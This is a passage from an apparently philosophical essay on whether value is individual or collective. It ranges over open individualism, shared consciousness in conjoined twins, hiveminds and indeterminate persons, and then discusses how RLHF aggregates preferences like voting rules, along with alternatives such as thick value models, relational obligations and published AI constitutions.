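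### What follows if everyone is the same person

If Zuboff and Kolak are right, a man who robs a stranger to pay for a holiday fails to see that the life he is damaging is his own. He is making the same kind of mistake as a man who ruins his old age for the sake of a weekend.

But the same reasoning removes the objection to giving Ana 25 units and Ben 1 instead of 10 each, which was that Ana's gain does nothing for Ben. If they are the same person, her gain is also his, and the unequal split is like Ana's years of hard training. One might still hesitate to concentrate so much hardship in one place, but the split would not be unfair to Ben.

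The view raises the same problem for relations between people. A promise gives someone else the power to release me from it, but if my father and I are the same person, it is unclear why I cannot release myself. Scheffler's argument that we have reason to value our relationships depends on there being at least two people in each. In Nautilus, Mørch admits that the view may bring a sense of "deep cosmic loneliness", because ultimately nobody else exists.

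Defenders can reply that human beings would still have separate points of view, memories and plans, which is all that friendship and promising require. This reply is reasonable, but it also restores Ben's complaint. He has his own point of view, and he experiences only the 1 unit in his own life, never Ana's 25. If having a separate point of view is enough to make the teacher's father someone she can owe something to, it is enough to make Ben someone we can treat unfairly.

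Without that reply, the view supports impartial concern for every conscious being but not loyalty. The teacher's father is no more herself than a stranger is, and the same is true of the people who speak her language. She might still look after him because she knows best what he needs, but that was John's reason for helping Anne in Railton's example, and it would disappear if someone else could care for him better. If a caged hen abroad were in worse pain than her father, she would have more reason to help the hen. The language would matter only for what it adds to conscious lives anywhere. Kolak's name for his position, "open individualism", fits because the position keeps value individualism and reduces the number of individuals to one.

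## Minds that could share experience

Zuboff and Kolak think that we are all one person, although none of us feels another's toothache. It might also be possible for two people to remain distinct and yet feel a single toothache. This would be shared consciousness in the strict sense, in which one experience has more than one subject. Two separate experiences that are exactly alike do not qualify. If strict sharing happens, one person's suffering can literally be someone else's too, and the argument from the separateness of persons has to allow for that.

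### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in October 2006, are conjoined at the head. A thin band of tissue appears to connect their brains at the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals. In *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, the journalist Dominus (2011) describes five days with the family when the girls were four. Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot, which Krista could not see, and Krista said, "Now do me." When their mother put a thermometer in Krista's mouth, Tatiana objected, "Not in mouth." Two years earlier, their neurosurgeon had covered Krista's eyes and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's, and electrodes on Krista's scalp picked up a strong response. The test also worked with the twins' roles reversed, but he did not publish the results.

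The girls nevertheless seem to be two people. One can sleep while the other is awake, and they fight, although a slap hurts both. One likes ketchup, and the other objects to the taste when her sister eats it. Dominus reports that Krista likes it, but Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, reports that Tatiana does. The discrepancy suggests how informal the record is. Cochrane noted that nobody had yet published a thorough first-hand scientific report, so philosophers have relied on journalism and television documentaries. The neuroscientist David Carmel suggested to Dominus that each girl might guess what her sister perceives from tiny movements she can feel. That could explain a correct answer about a hidden toy, but not the response to the strobe light.

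According to one documentary, scans showed each girl's brain handling signals from three of her own limbs and one of her sister's. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane proposes testing this by having them silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment.

Even a perfect score would show only that information passes between them. When both girls feel a pain in Krista's arm, there may be one pain that both have. Or the signal may divide before it becomes conscious, or Krista's pain may cause a copy in Tatiana, so that there are two. Cochrane argues that no practical test can distinguish sharing from copying, because the girls would act and speak in the same way. In principle, researchers could alter the quality of one girl's pain and see whether the other's could stay the same, but they lack such fine control over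 the brain. He therefore relies on a more general argument:

1. The brain has no single place where everything becomes conscious. Each part of an experience occurs where the brain processes that part.
2. The brain generally does not copy this content elsewhere, since evolution tends to reuse existing processes instead of duplicating them.
3. The brain processes pain partly in the thalamus and in earlier stages, and each twin has access to those stages in her sister.
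4. So when both girls feel a pain in Krista's arm, the same processing supplies part of the experience of each.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. On some theories, a signal becomes conscious only when it is available throughout a brain, so the twins might share only the unconscious beginnings of a pain. Cochrane replies that what makes a content conscious need not determine where that content is located, but he concedes that an extreme version of such theories would rule out sharing. His conclusion that the twins most likely share some experiences therefore depends on his view of consciousness being right.

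The twins may also share less than it seems. When Tatiana hurt her buttock in a sledging accident, both girls cried, but Krista said that she had felt it and that it had not hurt her. They may have shared the sensation without sharing its unpleasantness.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, by contrast, expects that if enough fibres connected two brains, both people would abruptly disappear and a single new mind would replace them (quoted in Mind Matters 2025). Michael Egnor, who was talking with him, replied that the Hogan twins were already a natural experiment. But the twins are a counterexample only if they share experiences. If each has her own copy of an experience, they may have too few connecting fibres to reach Koch's threshold.

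### Can one experience belong to two people?

Many philosophers think that experiences are private by nature, so nobody else could have mine. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, distinguishes two facts that usually go together. When I see a screen and hear traffic, both experiences are mine, and I also experience them together. Roelofs asks whether different people's experiences could be joined in the same way.

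In one argument against shared experience, Ana's experience of red is joined to Ben's experience of blue. Someone must have the larger experience that contains both. If an experience can belong to only one subject, that subject is Ana, because the red is hers, and also Ben, because the blue is his. So Ana and Ben must have been the same person from the start.

Roelofs answers that things with parts in common often share a single instance of a property. If conjoined twins share a liver, both metabolise alcohol, but the process happens only once. Similarly, if a man's head, torso and limbs weigh ten kilograms each, he weighs sixty kilograms, and his weight is not added to theirs to make 120. Subjects with parts in common could therefore share an experience. Privacy survives in a weaker form, as the claim that subjects with no parts in common cannot have the same experience. Pains would still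 be very different from chairs, which anyone can observe.

This defence surprisingly implies that if a radio link joined some of Ana's experiences to some of Ben's, the pair, or some larger group containing them, would also be a conscious subject. Ana and Ben could still be conscious subjects themselves.

Another objection is that experiences alter one another, as when a mood changes how something sounds. An experience that Ana shared with Ben would then have to feel different to each of them. Roelofs replies that the effect depends on which experiences are joined, not on who has them. Ana's experience of red could be affected by Ben's experience of blue even though she has no experience of blue. Roelofs suggests this might be like seeing the front of a coffee cup and being aware that it has a back. The comparison clarifies the idea but does not show that any brain works this way.

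### What links between brains have done

No experiment has joined two people's experiences. Zohny and Savulescu, in *When Two Become One*, describe BrainNet, a 2019 system in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see the screen, and electrodes on their scalps recorded their decisions about rotating a block. The system sent these decisions over the internet to a "receiver" who could not see the screen. The receiver got them through magnetic stimulation of the visual part of the brain and acted on them.

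Other devices read brain activity without linking brains. Two of the systems that Zohny and Savulescu discuss turned neural signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute, and a third used brain scans and a language model to reconstruct speech that people heard or imagined. All of these systems, including BrainNet, are new ways to communicate. The receiver in BrainNet learned what the senders had decided but did not share their experience of deciding.

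Sending someone a copy of an experience would be a kind of telepathy, and it would not change the moral boundary between the two people. In neural mindmelding, two mostly distinct people share some of the very same mental states, as the Hogan twins may. A hive mind is a whole with its own mind that inherits some of its mental states from the smaller minds that compose it. Some writers have wondered whether an ant colony is one. Hive minds raise the question of what the whole is owed, and mindmelding raises the question of how to count shared mental states.

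### Does a shared pain count once or twice?

Suppose Ana and Ben share a single pain of 10, while Carla and Dev have separate pains of 6 each. A doctor can treat only one pair at a time.

| What the doctor counts | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev | Whom she helps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pains | 10 | 12 | Carla and Dev |
| People in pain, weighted by how much each feels | 20 | 12 | Ana and Ben |

Counting the shared pain once seems unfair, since Ana and Ben are each in worse pain than either of the others. But counting it once for each person can also give absurd results. Some philosophers think that you and all of you except one cell are both conscious, along with a vast number of other overlapping parts. A large person contains more such parts than a small one, so hitting a large person's hand with a hammer would be far worse than hitting a small person's. Parfit's imagined operation, in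 which one person divides into two, raises the same difficulty. David Lewis held that both later people already exist before the operation and share a life until then. If so, a headache the day before would count double.

One solution is to count a shared pain once but to locate most of its badness in what it contributes to each person's wider experience. The taste of ketchup gets its value this way, since one twin enjoys it and the other cannot stand it, and the taste is neither good nor bad in itself. Pain might be similar. The blow that Ana and Ben both feel also causes Ana's fear and Ben's despair, which they do not share.

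Let *s* be the part of the 10 that lies in the shared sensation itself, and suppose that each of them suffers the rest separately. The total is then

*s* + 2(10 − *s*) = 20 − *s*

Ana and Ben come first as long as *s* is less than 8. If they share everything, including their fears, the total falls to 10. That seems more acceptable than it did at first, because people who share every thought and feeling are hardly two people. The solution assumes that unpleasantness depends on the rest of a person's mind. If a separate brain mechanism produced it, *s* could be close to 10 even for people who shared little else.

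Javier-Castellanos, who used the case of the twins to object to counting pains, argued in 2023 that pains are bad only because they are bad for those who feel them. Value individualists should find this persuasive. The formula answers the objection for most of the suffering, but it still counts the shared sensation only once, although it is bad for two people.

The puzzle matters most to people who add up suffering. Someone who compares one person's complaint with another's, as Scanlon does, would say the doctor should help Ana and Ben first, however many pains there are, because each has a complaint of 10 and nobody else's is above 6.

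Sharing an experience affects the separateness of persons in one respect. If the doctor relieves Ana's pain, she also relieves Ben's, because it is the same pain. But Ana's holiday still does nothing for Ben, and as long as most of their lives are separate, their shared experience does not justify sacrificing one for the other.

### The case for a hivemind

Some philosophers think that people might have good reason to go much further. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, distinguish a broad sense of "hivemind", in which individuals together form a further agent that matters morally, from a narrow sense, in which they dissolve into it and no longer matter separately. They think the difference is one of degree, and that groups can be unified in two ways:

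- Rational unity is the extent to which members share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Couples and companies already have some of it, as accounts of group agents claim.
- Phenomenological unity is the extent to which members see, hear and feel the same things.

A group can have much of one and little of the other. To test the extreme case, Danaher and Petersen imagine that a collective like the Borg in *Star Trek* visits Earth but lets each of us choose whether to join. They claim that joining could be desirable, but not that it would be best.

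They begin by pointing out that moral opinion has changed enormously. Most Europeans of the late 1700s probably accepted slavery, so they argue that we should be open to the possibility that our individualism is also mistaken. This is a fair plea for humility, but the example supports individualism, because opponents of slavery persuaded people to take more individuals seriously.

One of four arguments for joining a hivemind appeals to intimacy. Even lovers have no direct access to each other's minds, and a hivemind would remove that barrier. Danaher and Petersen give two replies to the objection that intimacy requires two people. They say that a partial merger would leave the two distinct, and that nothing in the idea of intimacy requires stopping there. The first reply is good, but it supports only a link between people who remain distinct. The second is doubtful, because if Ana and Ben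 became one mind, neither would have anyone to be close to.

Another argument is that closer rational unity would help people solve problems they cannot solve alone. Research now depends on large teams, and sometimes no single author understands the whole of a scientific paper. Someone may object that an achievement is valuable only if individuals achieve it. But as Danaher and Petersen say, it matters much more that somebody finds a cure for cancer than who does.

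They also argue, citing Parfit's change of outlook, that individualism encourages bias towards oneself. A single hivemind would lack the distinctions that selfishness depends on. They admit that individualism is also a source of care, courage and responsibility.

The last argument is about meaning. On the main secular theories, a life is meaningful because it contains certain satisfactions, because it brings about something valuable, or both. A collective mind could meet any of these conditions. Robert Nozick thought that meaning comes from connecting with something beyond our limits, and joining a larger mind would literally do this. The members might take part in a life that outlasts their bodies.

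None of these arguments shows that the merged mind would have good goals. People can be intimate while planning a murder. Better problem-solving makes a mind more effective at whatever it is trying to do, and Danaher and Petersen lean towards the view that achievement is good only when its ends are. The argument from impartiality works only inside the hivemind. If half the teacher's town merged, the members would stop favouring themselves over one another, but they could still favour themselves over the other half. Even if every human joined, animals would remain outside. On a purely subjective theory of meaning, a mind that found satisfaction in cruelty could have a meaningful life. An objective theory makes valuable ends a condition of meaning, so it cannot show that the merged mind would have them.

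Happy members would not guarantee a happy hivemind either. If the value of a feeling depends on the mind it belongs to, a hivemind of contented people might be miserable, particularly if each person were a very small part of it.

### Three objections to merging

The replies that Korsgaard and Christie made to Parfit also count against hiveminds. Danaher and Petersen answer that technology could remove the practical and natural barriers on which those replies rely. They add that some people already feel little attachment to a lasting self, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, who describes himself as a succession of short-lived selves. But Strawson's description is about unity over time. He could doubt that he is the same self as last year without doubting that his present headache is his and not his neighbour's. Danaher and Petersen also suggest that a hivemind might be a larger individual,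 as Rovane's group persons are. If so, individualism still holds, and the hivemind is one more person whose claims count.

The next objection is historical. Communist and nationalist regimes put the group first and sacrificed millions of people to it. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes did not want to create a single mind, that coercion caused much of the suffering, and that the technology for real unity did not exist. Coercion certainly did much of the harm, but people inside those regimes could still see that something was wrong because they had kept their own judgement, which nobody would have after a complete merger.

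Joining would therefore have to be voluntary, which raises the question of whether anyone can consent to it, since a person cannot validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen think the cases differ because a slave keeps a sense of self but loses freedom, whereas someone who joins a partial hivemind could keep the right to leave. Full merger would be more like voluntary euthanasia, and they advise people to try moderate forms first.

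The comparison with euthanasia answers the objection about consent, but it also shows how much the other arguments have to justify. People usually choose euthanasia to escape suffering, whereas a healthy person who merged completely would give up her life for benefits that would go to something else. Other people also have claims on her. If the language teacher dissolved into a hivemind, her father would lose his daughter, and her consent would not settle what she owed him.

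### Patients and persons who cannot be counted

Doctors may have to deal with partial mergers of minds long before anyone can form a hivemind. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a therapy patient, Sarah, who has linked herself to her partner with homemade equipment. Bands of electrodes detect when either of them thinks "yes", "no" or "I love you", and an earpiece plays the message in a copy of the sender's voice. While Sarah is talking to the therapist, her palm grows warm because her partner is imagining holding her hand.

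When a patient shares experience with a partner, the therapist has to decide whether she is treating one person or a couple, and what confidentiality means if the partner may be listening in. Zohny and Savulescu think that medical ethics centred on the individual still largely works, as long as each patient's interests remain identifiable. Therapists already treat people who are influenced by their partners and parents. The degree of merger depends on how much thought and feeling two people share, how quickly information passes between them and how fast the merger happens. A gradual merger might preserve both patients' identities, while a sudden one might resemble death, with a new person taking their place.

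Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a case in which that condition fails. Borrowing from a novel by Ann Leckie, they imagine an orbiting computer connected to 200 humanoid robots, though they allow that the bodies might have organic brains instead. If each unit thinks for itself and they only exchange messages, there are 201 minds. If the connections are so fast and direct that it hardly matters where any thinking happens, there is one mind.

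If the connections are added gradually, there seems to be no exact point at which 201 minds become one. At intermediate stages, the number of persons is indeterminate. Nobody could say how many persons would die if the system were destroyed, or who had made a promise spoken by one robot. A robot that threw itself into a volcano on the computer's instructions might be a person committing suicide or a limb that a larger person had chosen to lose.

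Koch's prediction of an abrupt change would avoid this result. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that some gradual processes end suddenly, as when cooling water freezes. But they see no reason why every way of connecting minds should produce such a jump, or why the jump should come exactly when many persons become one. Their argument assumes that connections between thinking parts determine how many minds there are. People who believe in indivisible souls can reject it, as can people who think there is always a definite fact about whose experience is whose.

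Both pairs of philosophers could be right. Sarah and her partner are easy to tell apart, and the twins, whose minds are much more closely connected, still have different allergies, tastes and tempers. A doctor can ask what is good for each of them. In the intermediate cases, she would not know how many patients she had, and a normative individualist could not say how many parties were owed a justification. A utilitarian could still count pains without knowing how many people there were, but Rawls and Nozick would need to know, because their objection to trading one person's loss for another's gain applies only if there are two people.

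## Individual and collective values in the design of AI

A company that trains a language model, a program that generates text, has to act on some answer to the dispute over individualism, which philosophers can leave open. Millions of people use the same model and want different things from it. Most developers have started with individuals' preferences and combined them, much as Harsanyi's observer does. Some critics object to how developers combine preferences, and others think developers should start from something other than individuals' preferences.

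### One score from many comparisons

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It uses their choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores any answer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

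The scores come from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring answer a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

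Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that training AI on people's comparisons of answers treats those people as interchangeable and counts their disagreements as random errors about one right answer. That is reasonable when some of them have misread a recipe, but when they disagree about abortion, training also determines whose view prevails, even if nobody at the company meant to choose.

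Suppose the language teacher's town commissions a chatbot, and 100 residents compare three of its answers. Answer A is only in the national language, B is in both languages, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty people rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| | 60 people | 40 people | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first (2 points) | third (0 points) | 120 |
| B | second (1 point) | first (2 points) | 140 |
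| C | third (0 points) | second (1 point) | 40 |

A beats B by 60 votes to 40, and beats C by the same margin. But under the Borda count, a points-based scoring method, B beats A by 140 to 120.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that reward training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, provided that there are enough comparisons and nothing restricts the scores. The best-fitting scores correctly predict the share of comparisons that each answer won. Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 70 per cent, because 40 people prefer it to A and all 100 prefer it to C. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores predict that 58 per cent of people will choose B over A, although only 40 per cent did.

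Someone who wants to protect the worst-off person could reasonably prefer B. If A wins, forty people get the answer they like least, and if B wins, nobody gets worse than a second choice. But B wins only because C was also on the list. If the developer had generated only one bilingual answer, A would have won. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the result may depend on how often each answer happened to come up. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

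People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the sixty falsely rank C second, the totals become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, and the majority's choice, A, wins.

### What researchers have learned since 2023

Later work has shown that the voting rule depends on how the developer handles the comparisons. Many prominent developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the town's case, A wins both of its contests and comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training follows majority preferences if a single person judges each pair. But if one resident chosen at random compares A with B, there is a 40 per cent chance that the only label goes to B,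 even though most residents prefer A.

Developers can also choose a rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) reports experiments that reproduced different classical voting rules by changing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Another method, Nash learning, drops the single score and looks for the mixture of answers that does best against any rival mixture. In the town, it would always give A. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would spread its answers over all three.

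None of these rules takes into account how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of them well off, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Most would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80 of 100 customers each lose 1 unit of well-being by reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 10. Mentioning it produces a net gain of 120 units, but 80 of the 100 customers prefer that the chatbot leave it out.

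Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can make the same choices on average and still differ in total well-being. They also compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The total is the same, and a single comparison from each person cannot show which answer is more equal. Two comparisons from each person can be enough under some conditions, so developers who care about distribution can collect a second.

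Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, wider where people disagree. They tested it on data in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of the test prompts designed to trick chatbots. When the new model ranked answers by the low end of their range, this fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy in recognising helpful answers fell from 68 to 66 per cent. Ranking by the low end gives a serious objection more weight than mild approval, so it is closer to Scanlon's test than to adding up everyone's preferences.

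### Preferences as the wrong target

Changing the voting rule does not satisfy people who think preferences are the wrong thing to combine. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters but do not settle it. They add that reward training usually collects judgements about whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than preferences. The target is therefore a standard, which people's choices help a model learn.

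Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train each system to meet the standards of its social role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who does not pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard, respects the user's values as well as her latest request, and refuses to help her harm others. If the teacher asked such an assistant about the job abroad, it would help her think and leave the decision to her. Like Confucian role ethics, the proposal takes standards from a role, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate those standards on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject.

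This makes them normative individualists who reject adding up benefits across people. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, and they suggest giving the copyright holders a veto. For judgements about harmful content, they suggest asking the people it would hurt most, or even giving all the weight to the strongest objection. They are less clear about ties between people. Their assistant must not help the teacher harm her father, but its role doesn't define how much attention it should give to the fact that he is her father.

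People may also fail to agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can use the norms people would agree to, that groups can run separate systems where these do not affect outsiders, and that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences. The last point is plausible, but the first leaves developers to judge what other people would accept, and developers have a stake in the answer.

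A system meant to satisfy people's preferences may also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if satisfaction is the only test, we cannot tell a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Friedman's account of autonomy faces the same difficulty with upbringing, and a chatbot that a person consults every day could have a similar influence.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) seeks to protect users through their relation to developers. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to act loyally for another person. If developers are fiduciaries, they owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A company that trains its assistant to keep people talking may breach its duty of loyalty even if no user is harmed. It would have to remove the conflict of interest, neutralise it or stop the practice. These are special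 obligations, but they are owed to individual users, so a normative individualist can welcome them.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) take the criticism of preferences further, arguing that a list of preferences does not show whether someone puts her career before her family out of ambition or because of social pressure. It also omits the meaning of shared practices. People applaud after a concert because applause is how an audience expresses appreciation, and an individual preference for clapping does not capture this.

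Edelman and colleagues also object to values written as plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful. If a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" does not settle whether the assistant should provide them so the student passes or withhold them so the student learns. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", whose structure specifies what can count as a value and how one value can improve on another, without dictating which values people should hold.

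Their main example is moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues introduced in 2024. A chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how an assistant should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good reply, rather than whether they are for or against abortion. Other participants then judge whether one person's value is a wiser version of another's, and these judgements link the values into a graph. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and the same proportion thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

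The trial tested a way of collecting values but did not show how a model trained on them behaves. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models remain mostly theoretical. Their approach also gives great power to whoever decides what counts as a value. They treat "Abolish the Police" as a slogan that may stand in for concerns about safety or resources. But for some people it is their considered position, and translating it into something gentler changes what they said.

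Thick models can include the kind of shared goods Taylor described, since they can represent a practice whose meaning depends on other people. Whether they go beyond value individualism depends on how developers use them. A graph built from interviews with individuals still records what those individuals care about, so the teacher's language would appear only if one of them mentioned it.

### Obligations that nobody chose

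In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) claim that "relational obligations are not preferences". A preference is something a person would choose if asked, but an obligation can arise from how a relationship develops, without anyone choosing it. Pasandi and Pasandi focus on companion chatbots, which remember their users, imitate sympathy and keep a steady personality. In 2023 the makers of Replika, one such chatbot, changed its personality, and a later study found that the change had harmed users' mental health. Comparing single answers could not have revealed this harm, because users' attachment to the chatbot had grown over months.

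Pasandi and Pasandi would have developers assess the relationships a product is designed to create before releasing it. Developers' obligations would then increase over four levels, from ordinary tools to deep bonds. At the top level, a company could not alter an AI companion's personality without a transition plan. The proposal has not been tested, and they admit that nobody yet has a validated way to measure how attached a user is.

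They are right that obligations are not preferences. The teacher might prefer never to think about her father again, and she would still owe him something. But the Replika case does not need a relational theory, because any individualist can condemn a company for encouraging people to depend on its product and then hurting them. Relations matter more to a further proposal, that an AI at the top level should itself receive some moral consideration as a precaution, whether or not it is conscious. Two identical companions would then differ in status because one had a devoted user and the other had none, which repeats the problem of the unloved foundling.

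Relational thinkers do not all draw this conclusion. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) uses ubuntu to criticise the idea of the person as a rational individual, which he thinks shaped AI from the start. He argues that automated decisions in policing or lending damage the relationships through which people become persons, partly because the people most affected take no part in the design and because a few companies control the data and the machines. In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who also draws on ubuntu, argues that designers should start with the people a system is likely to harm most and try to understand their situation before predicting their behaviour. In 2020, she and Jelle van Dijk argued against rights for robots, because they see machines as part of the relations between people and think that talk of robot rights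 distracts from human welfare.

Such views would change who builds and owns a system more than how it scores answers. Some projects already work this way. Masakhane, a network of researchers across Africa, lists among its values the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In 2020 it reported machine translation results for more than 30 African languages, and many of the contributors had no formal training in the field. In New Zealand, about 2,500 people helped the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collect more than 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days. Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser for the Māori language and has kept control of the recordings on behalf of the community. The teacher's neighbours could do the same, and a value individualist could support them for the sake of the people who speak the language. These projects show that communities can build useful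 tools together, but they do not test whether ubuntu gives a chatbot better moral judgement.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots give personal ties too little weight by ordinary standards. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people's judgements of cases such as breaking a law to help someone changed considerably when that person was a parent instead of a stranger. The judgements of many language models changed less, or inconsistently. This does not prove the models wrong, since people may favour relatives too much. But a model that advises millions of people about their parents will spread whatever attitude to family ties its training happened to give it.

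### What developers have written down

AI developers increasingly write documents stating the values they want their systems to have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write one in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic trained one small model on the principles that won broad support and another on principles of its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

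The participants also voted on proposals about the philosophical dispute. One was that an AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Each appealed to only one of the two main groups of voters, so Anthropic included neither. The public principles therefore left out the questions on which people disagreed most. Edelman and colleagues add that some proposals, such as that an AI should be fun, are too vague to guide a model across many situations.

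The companies' own documents are longer and more specific. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, several times in 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Claude should respect their choices and care about their long-term good. Businesses that build on Claude may limit what it does for users but may not turn it against them. | The assistant should help users on their own terms, within limits that OpenAI and then the businesses using it set. It should not pursue an agenda of its own. |
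| Other people | Claude should be honest and considerate towards them, even in a negotiation where it represents only the user. | The assistant should not help users cause serious harm to others. |
| Society | Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately and should protect people's ability to think for themselves. | OpenAI rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and undermining participation in civic life. |

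Anthropic and OpenAI both begin from the user and treat everyone else mainly as people the system must not wrong. They consider the user's relationships as part of the user's interests. Anthropic wants Claude to care whether a person who turns to it for emotional support has other support as well, and OpenAI has required its assistant since October 2025 to respect users' ties to people in the real world. Either rule might benefit a daughter who talked to the assistant every evening instead of to her father, but the reason would be that isolation is bad for her, not that she owes him a call.

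Anthropic's reasoning about society is less individualist. The company observes that people who seized power unjustly have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help. This check on power is collective, since no single refusal can provide it, but its purpose is to protect individuals.

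Each document combines a few absolute limits with many considerations that the model has to weigh. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, formalise this structure by treating norms as constraints that define the acceptable actions, and values as quantities to maximise among those actions. Nozick's rights would be constraints, and Harsanyi's sum would be a quantity to maximise. Sileno and Zurek give care ethics a different task, governing how the people a rule affects make themselves heard when others set or revise it. They leave the procedures for this to future work. Neither company has given most of the people its models affect a formal part in revising its document.

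### The common good and the people it may override

Some traditions deny that one must choose between the common good and the individual, as Anthropic's voters had to. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on protecting human beings in the age of AI, belongs to a tradition of Catholic social teaching that joins the dignity of each person to the common good. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council described the common good as the social conditions that allow groups and their individual members to reach their own fulfilment. Because the common good in this sense is not a sum, a large gain for the many cannot make up for shutting someone out. The council also called the person the subject and goal of all social institutions, but added that people find themselves only by giving themselves to others.

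On this view, a chatbot that stopped telling poor pupils about grants would damage the common good even if most customers were happier. The tradition also holds that larger bodies should leave smaller ones to do what they can for themselves, which would support a town that wanted to run its own language technology. The tradition gives little help with the town's choice between A and B, because both answers leave everyone able to take part. Whoever defines human fulfilment can also still impose that definition on people who reject it.

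The worry about building collective values into AI is that they will become the values of whoever speaks for the collective. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold the state's "core socialist values" and forbid content that calls for overturning the socialist system. A dissident who asks such a service about a banned protest is worse off than a member of an outvoted minority, because nobody counted the dissident's preference.

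Starting from individuals does not remove the danger to minorities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda-style training can smooth away rare but important preferences, and in the Pell Grant example the poor pupils lose out to a majority of private preferences. Minorities therefore need protection from aggregated preferences as well as from doctrines, and developers have several ways to provide it.

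Collective Constitutional AI looked for agreement across groups. The voting software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 95 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of an equally large group support one statement, while 60 per cent of each support another. The first statement would win a simple vote by 65 per cent to 60, but the second has the higher score, 0.36 to 0.33. Each group therefore has something close to a veto, though a minority too small or too scattered to form a group does not.

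Developers can also stop looking for a single answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that choosing one winner misrepresents a divided population, and proposes that a model's behaviour should reflect the size of each group. In the town, that might mean giving A in about 60 per cent of answers and B in the rest. Halpern and colleagues describe other approaches, such as training several reward models or adapting one to each user. These approaches work well for choices that mainly affect the person asking, such as the forty residents' preference for bilingual answers. They work badly when one user's answer harms someone else. For example, a group that enjoys racist jokes is not entitled to receive them in proportion to its size. Personalisation also risks confining people to the views they already hold.

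The best reply to the worry about minorities is to protect some individual interests before any aggregation, as von der Pfordten does with his individual zone and Metz does with human dignity. The right kind of relational theory can do this as well as an individualist one can. Someone still has to decide which interests to protect, and minorities will want a say in that decision.

### One AI, many copies

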